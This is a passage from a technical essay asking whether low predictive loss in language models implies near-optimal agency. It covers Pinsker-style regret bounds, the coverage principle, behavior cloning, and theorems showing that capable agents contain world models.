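Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to study which assumptions a learning method makes and what kinds of data they suit. Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction's guarantee depends on simplicity, though the method is often taken to justify a preference for simple explanations. The guarantee comes from giving some weight to every computable source, and would still hold if the weights did not favour short programs.

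These are good objections to saying only that a model "approximates Solomonoff induction", but they don't rule out every comparison with an ideal. Bushnaq's bound, for instance, limits how many bits a predictor can fall behind a definite set of programs. A claim of that form about language models would give definite information about their distance from the best predictor. Neither Young and Witbrock nor Wan and Mei provide one.

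### From predicting text to acting well

Even if a model were close to the best predictor for its budget, it might be a poor agent, because predicting what people do is different from doing what works best. For example, a model trained on the games of ordinary club chess players could give the exact probability of each move they might make. Its excess loss would be zero, but if it chose moves with those probabilities, it would blunder as often as they do.

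Now suppose that the text comes from an expert who is as good as any agent can be, and that the model has an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token. This is a realistic figure, since Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats under Epoch AI's refit. Excess losses add up along a sequence, so over an answer of T tokens the total is 0.1T nats. This total is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's answers and the model's. Pinsker's inequality uses it to limit how much the two can differ in the probability of any outcome, including success:

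> difference in success rate ≤ √(0.1T / 2)

Because the expert is optimal, this difference is the model's regret.

| Tokens in the answer | Total excess loss (nats) | Largest possible difference in success rate (Pinsker) | Lowest possible success rate if the expert always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 22 points | 90% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50 points | 61% |
| 10 | 1 | 71 points | 37% |
| 20 | 2 | 100 points | 14% |
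| 100 | 10 | no limit | 0.005% |

Beyond 20 tokens, Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee. The last column uses a sharper bound for an expert who never fails. Under that bound, the model succeeds with probability at least e^(−0.1T), which is close to zero for a 100-token answer. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's on a 1,000-token answer, the excess loss would have to be at most 0.00002 nats per token, 5,000 times smaller than the 0.1 used here.

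These are worst cases. Two models with the same excess loss can behave very differently:

- The expert's next token is always certain, the model gives it a probability of 90.5%, and any mistake ruins the answer. The model succeeds only 0.005% of the time over 100 tokens.
- The expert uses two synonyms equally often, while the model uses one of them 71% of the time. If every token is a choice like this, the excess loss is also 0.1 nats per token, but the model succeeds as often as the expert.

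So the calculation shows that a small excess loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It is not evidence that any model behaves badly.

Average loss on ordinary text can also hide errors that matter. In Gwern's example, a model guesses at random between "he" and "she". Any reader would notice the mistakes, but fixing all of them would improve the model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Similarly, one very bad decision among millions can ruin a person's life. If a task's tokens make up a thousandth of the test text, an excess loss of 1 nat on each adds only 0.001 nats to the average.

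### Why models can act better than the bound suggests

Developers can often do much better than this bound by sampling several answers and keeping a good one. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies when this works. It defines the coverage profile as how often the expert writes an answer that the model is at least N times less likely to write than the expert is. If this is rare, about N samples from the model are usually enough to include an answer as good as the expert's, provided there is a way to recognise it.

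Coverage can be good even when the loss is very high. Suppose an unusual answer is correct for one question in a thousand and doesn't appear in a training set of 500 examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives that answer zero probability. Its expected excess loss is infinite, but it fails to cover the right answer on only 0.1% of questions.

Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training tends to produce good coverage, and that longer answers need not make coverage worse. The proof assumes that the model family contains the true source and that the training text already includes good answers to the task. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, total excess loss grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage did not get worse. Loss alone can be misleading, because during one training run the excess loss kept falling while coverage got worse, along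 with the chance of finding a correct answer in a large number of samples.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives another reason for optimism about long tasks. A learner watches n complete demonstrations by an expert, then picks the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the lowest log loss from a finite set that includes the expert's. The bound on the distance between the learner's whole course of action and the expert's shrinks as 1/n and does not contain the length of the task. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, this leads to a performance guarantee that doesn't depend on length either, so errors need not build up over a long task. But the guarantee depends on the number of demonstrations and the set of policies, and we can't infer either from a model's loss per token.

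Reinforcement learning is a more direct reason to expect good behaviour. It rewards models for completing tasks, so it can correct a harmful tendency that hardly affects the average loss. Capability can differ widely between models with almost the same base-model loss, as it does between GPT-4o and o3. This difference is a strong argument against judging an agent by the worst case its loss allows. It also undermines the inference that a model that predicts well must act near-optimally, since later training could greatly improve a model that now seems close to the optimum.

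Lower loss generally goes with higher capability, as in Ivanov's data on open reasoning models. Loss is therefore useful for forecasting which of two similar models will do better, but it doesn't identify the best possible agent. If reducing the loss still makes models more capable, current models are not optimal.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems don't require an agent to be fully optimal. Two of them concern what an agent must know about its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers agents that do well in many versions of an environment, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that achieve many goals in one environment.

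| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One decision, which does not affect the environment | A sequence of actions in a finite environment that the agent fully observes |
| Further conditions | The best decision depends on the environment | Fixed probabilities, and every state reachable from every other |
| Required competence | Low regret after every local change to the environment's variables, and every random mixture of such changes | At least 1 − δ times the best achievable success rate on every goal with up to n subgoals |
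| What the agent's choices reveal | An approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome | The approximate probability of each next state after each action |

Both proofs derive this knowledge from the point at which the agent's choice changes. In a simple illustration of Richens and Everitt's method, a doctor should treat a patient if the patient is more likely than not to have a disease. We tell the doctor that an outbreak has infected a randomly chosen fraction q of all patients, whether or not they already had the disease. If an ideal doctor starts treating when q passes 37.5%, the disease normally affects 20% of patients, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

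Richens and Everitt apply the same idea to every variable that affects the outcome. If the agent has zero regret, its choices determine the causal model exactly in all but a few finely balanced environments. If it has a small regret, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to that regret, and weak causal links may no longer be detectable.

In the 2025 theorem, we question the agent by giving it goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability P. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can pull the left lever and then have the door open at most k times in n presses, or pull the right lever and then have the door open more than k times in n presses. The agent's first move shows which result it is more likely to achieve. We can estimate P by changing k until the agent switches levers.

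If P̂ is the estimate obtained from the agent's choices, the theorem gives

> |P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is now the greatest number of subgoals and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. This requires surprisingly little competence when goals are long. Suppose an agent manages only a tenth of the best achievable success rate, so that δ = 0.9, on goals with up to 1,001 subgoals. For P = 0.5, the error is still at most 0.07. For a rare event with P = 0.001, however, the limit is 0.0045, more than four times P, so the agent may know very little about it.

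The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that depend only on the next state even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses a world model to plan.

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but language models usually sample their tokens from a distribution. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent in the door example that picks a lever by flipping a coin, then does everything else perfectly, always gets at least half of the best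 achievable success rate, yet we can't learn anything about P from its first move.

Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see the whole state of the environment. That version is less informative than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The goals also have no deadline, so an agent can succeed by moving at random after its first choice. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if taking longer were penalized.

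For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row. With these goals, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem, though this proof also assumes a failure rate below one half.

### Measuring competence instead of inferring it

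Loss, model size and training compute do not appear in any of these theorems. The theorems require low regret relative to the best possible policy, even if that policy needs far more computation than the agent has. Being close to the best agent for a given budget is therefore not enough to meet the requirement. For example, a door might open only when an agent enters the prime factors of a new 1,000-digit number. An agent with unlimited computation would always succeed, but no known program could do so on an ordinary inference budget. The best agent within that budget may therefore fail almost every time, far too often for the theorems to give a useful result. In such cases, the last step of the four-part argument fails even if the first three claims are true.

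The theorems can still apply to current models. Someone could test an agent on the relevant goals and see whether it succeeds often enough, without relying on the training frontier or the best predictor. This is the strongest argument for applying such theorems to real models, because moderate competence is much easier to establish than near-optimality. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only n goals, far fewer than the full set in the theorem's premise.

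Their experiments suggest that even requiring agents to do reasonably well on every goal may be stricter than necessary. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's error limit useless. But the probabilities recovered from the agents' choices were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

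A similar test for a language model would need a simulated environment in which researchers can calculate the best achievable success rate. Most benchmarks don't allow this calculation. A model that scores 80% could have high regret if a perfect agent would score 100%, or none if the remaining questions have no reliable answer. A good result in one simulated environment would also be weak evidence of what the model knows about the rest of the world.

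### Far from optimal doesn't mean weak or safe

A model can also be far from optimal without being weak. The best chess programs easily beat every human player, although none of them plays perfectly and newer versions still beat older ones. Whether a model can do a job or break into a computer system depends on its ability relative to the difficulty of that task, which we can't infer from how far it is from the best possible agent.

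A large gap can also be a reason for more caution. If a much better program would fit the same inference budget, developers may find it, and the model could become far more capable without costing more to run. Open models with about 30 billion parameters have improved greatly since 2023, and a rule that limited only model size would not have prevented this.

Some safety methods may work less well on agents further from optimal. Richens and colleagues suggest that researchers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The guarantee of the extracted model's accuracy weakens as the agent's failure rate rises. An agent that often fails could still do serious harm, and researchers would learn less about its predictions from its choices.
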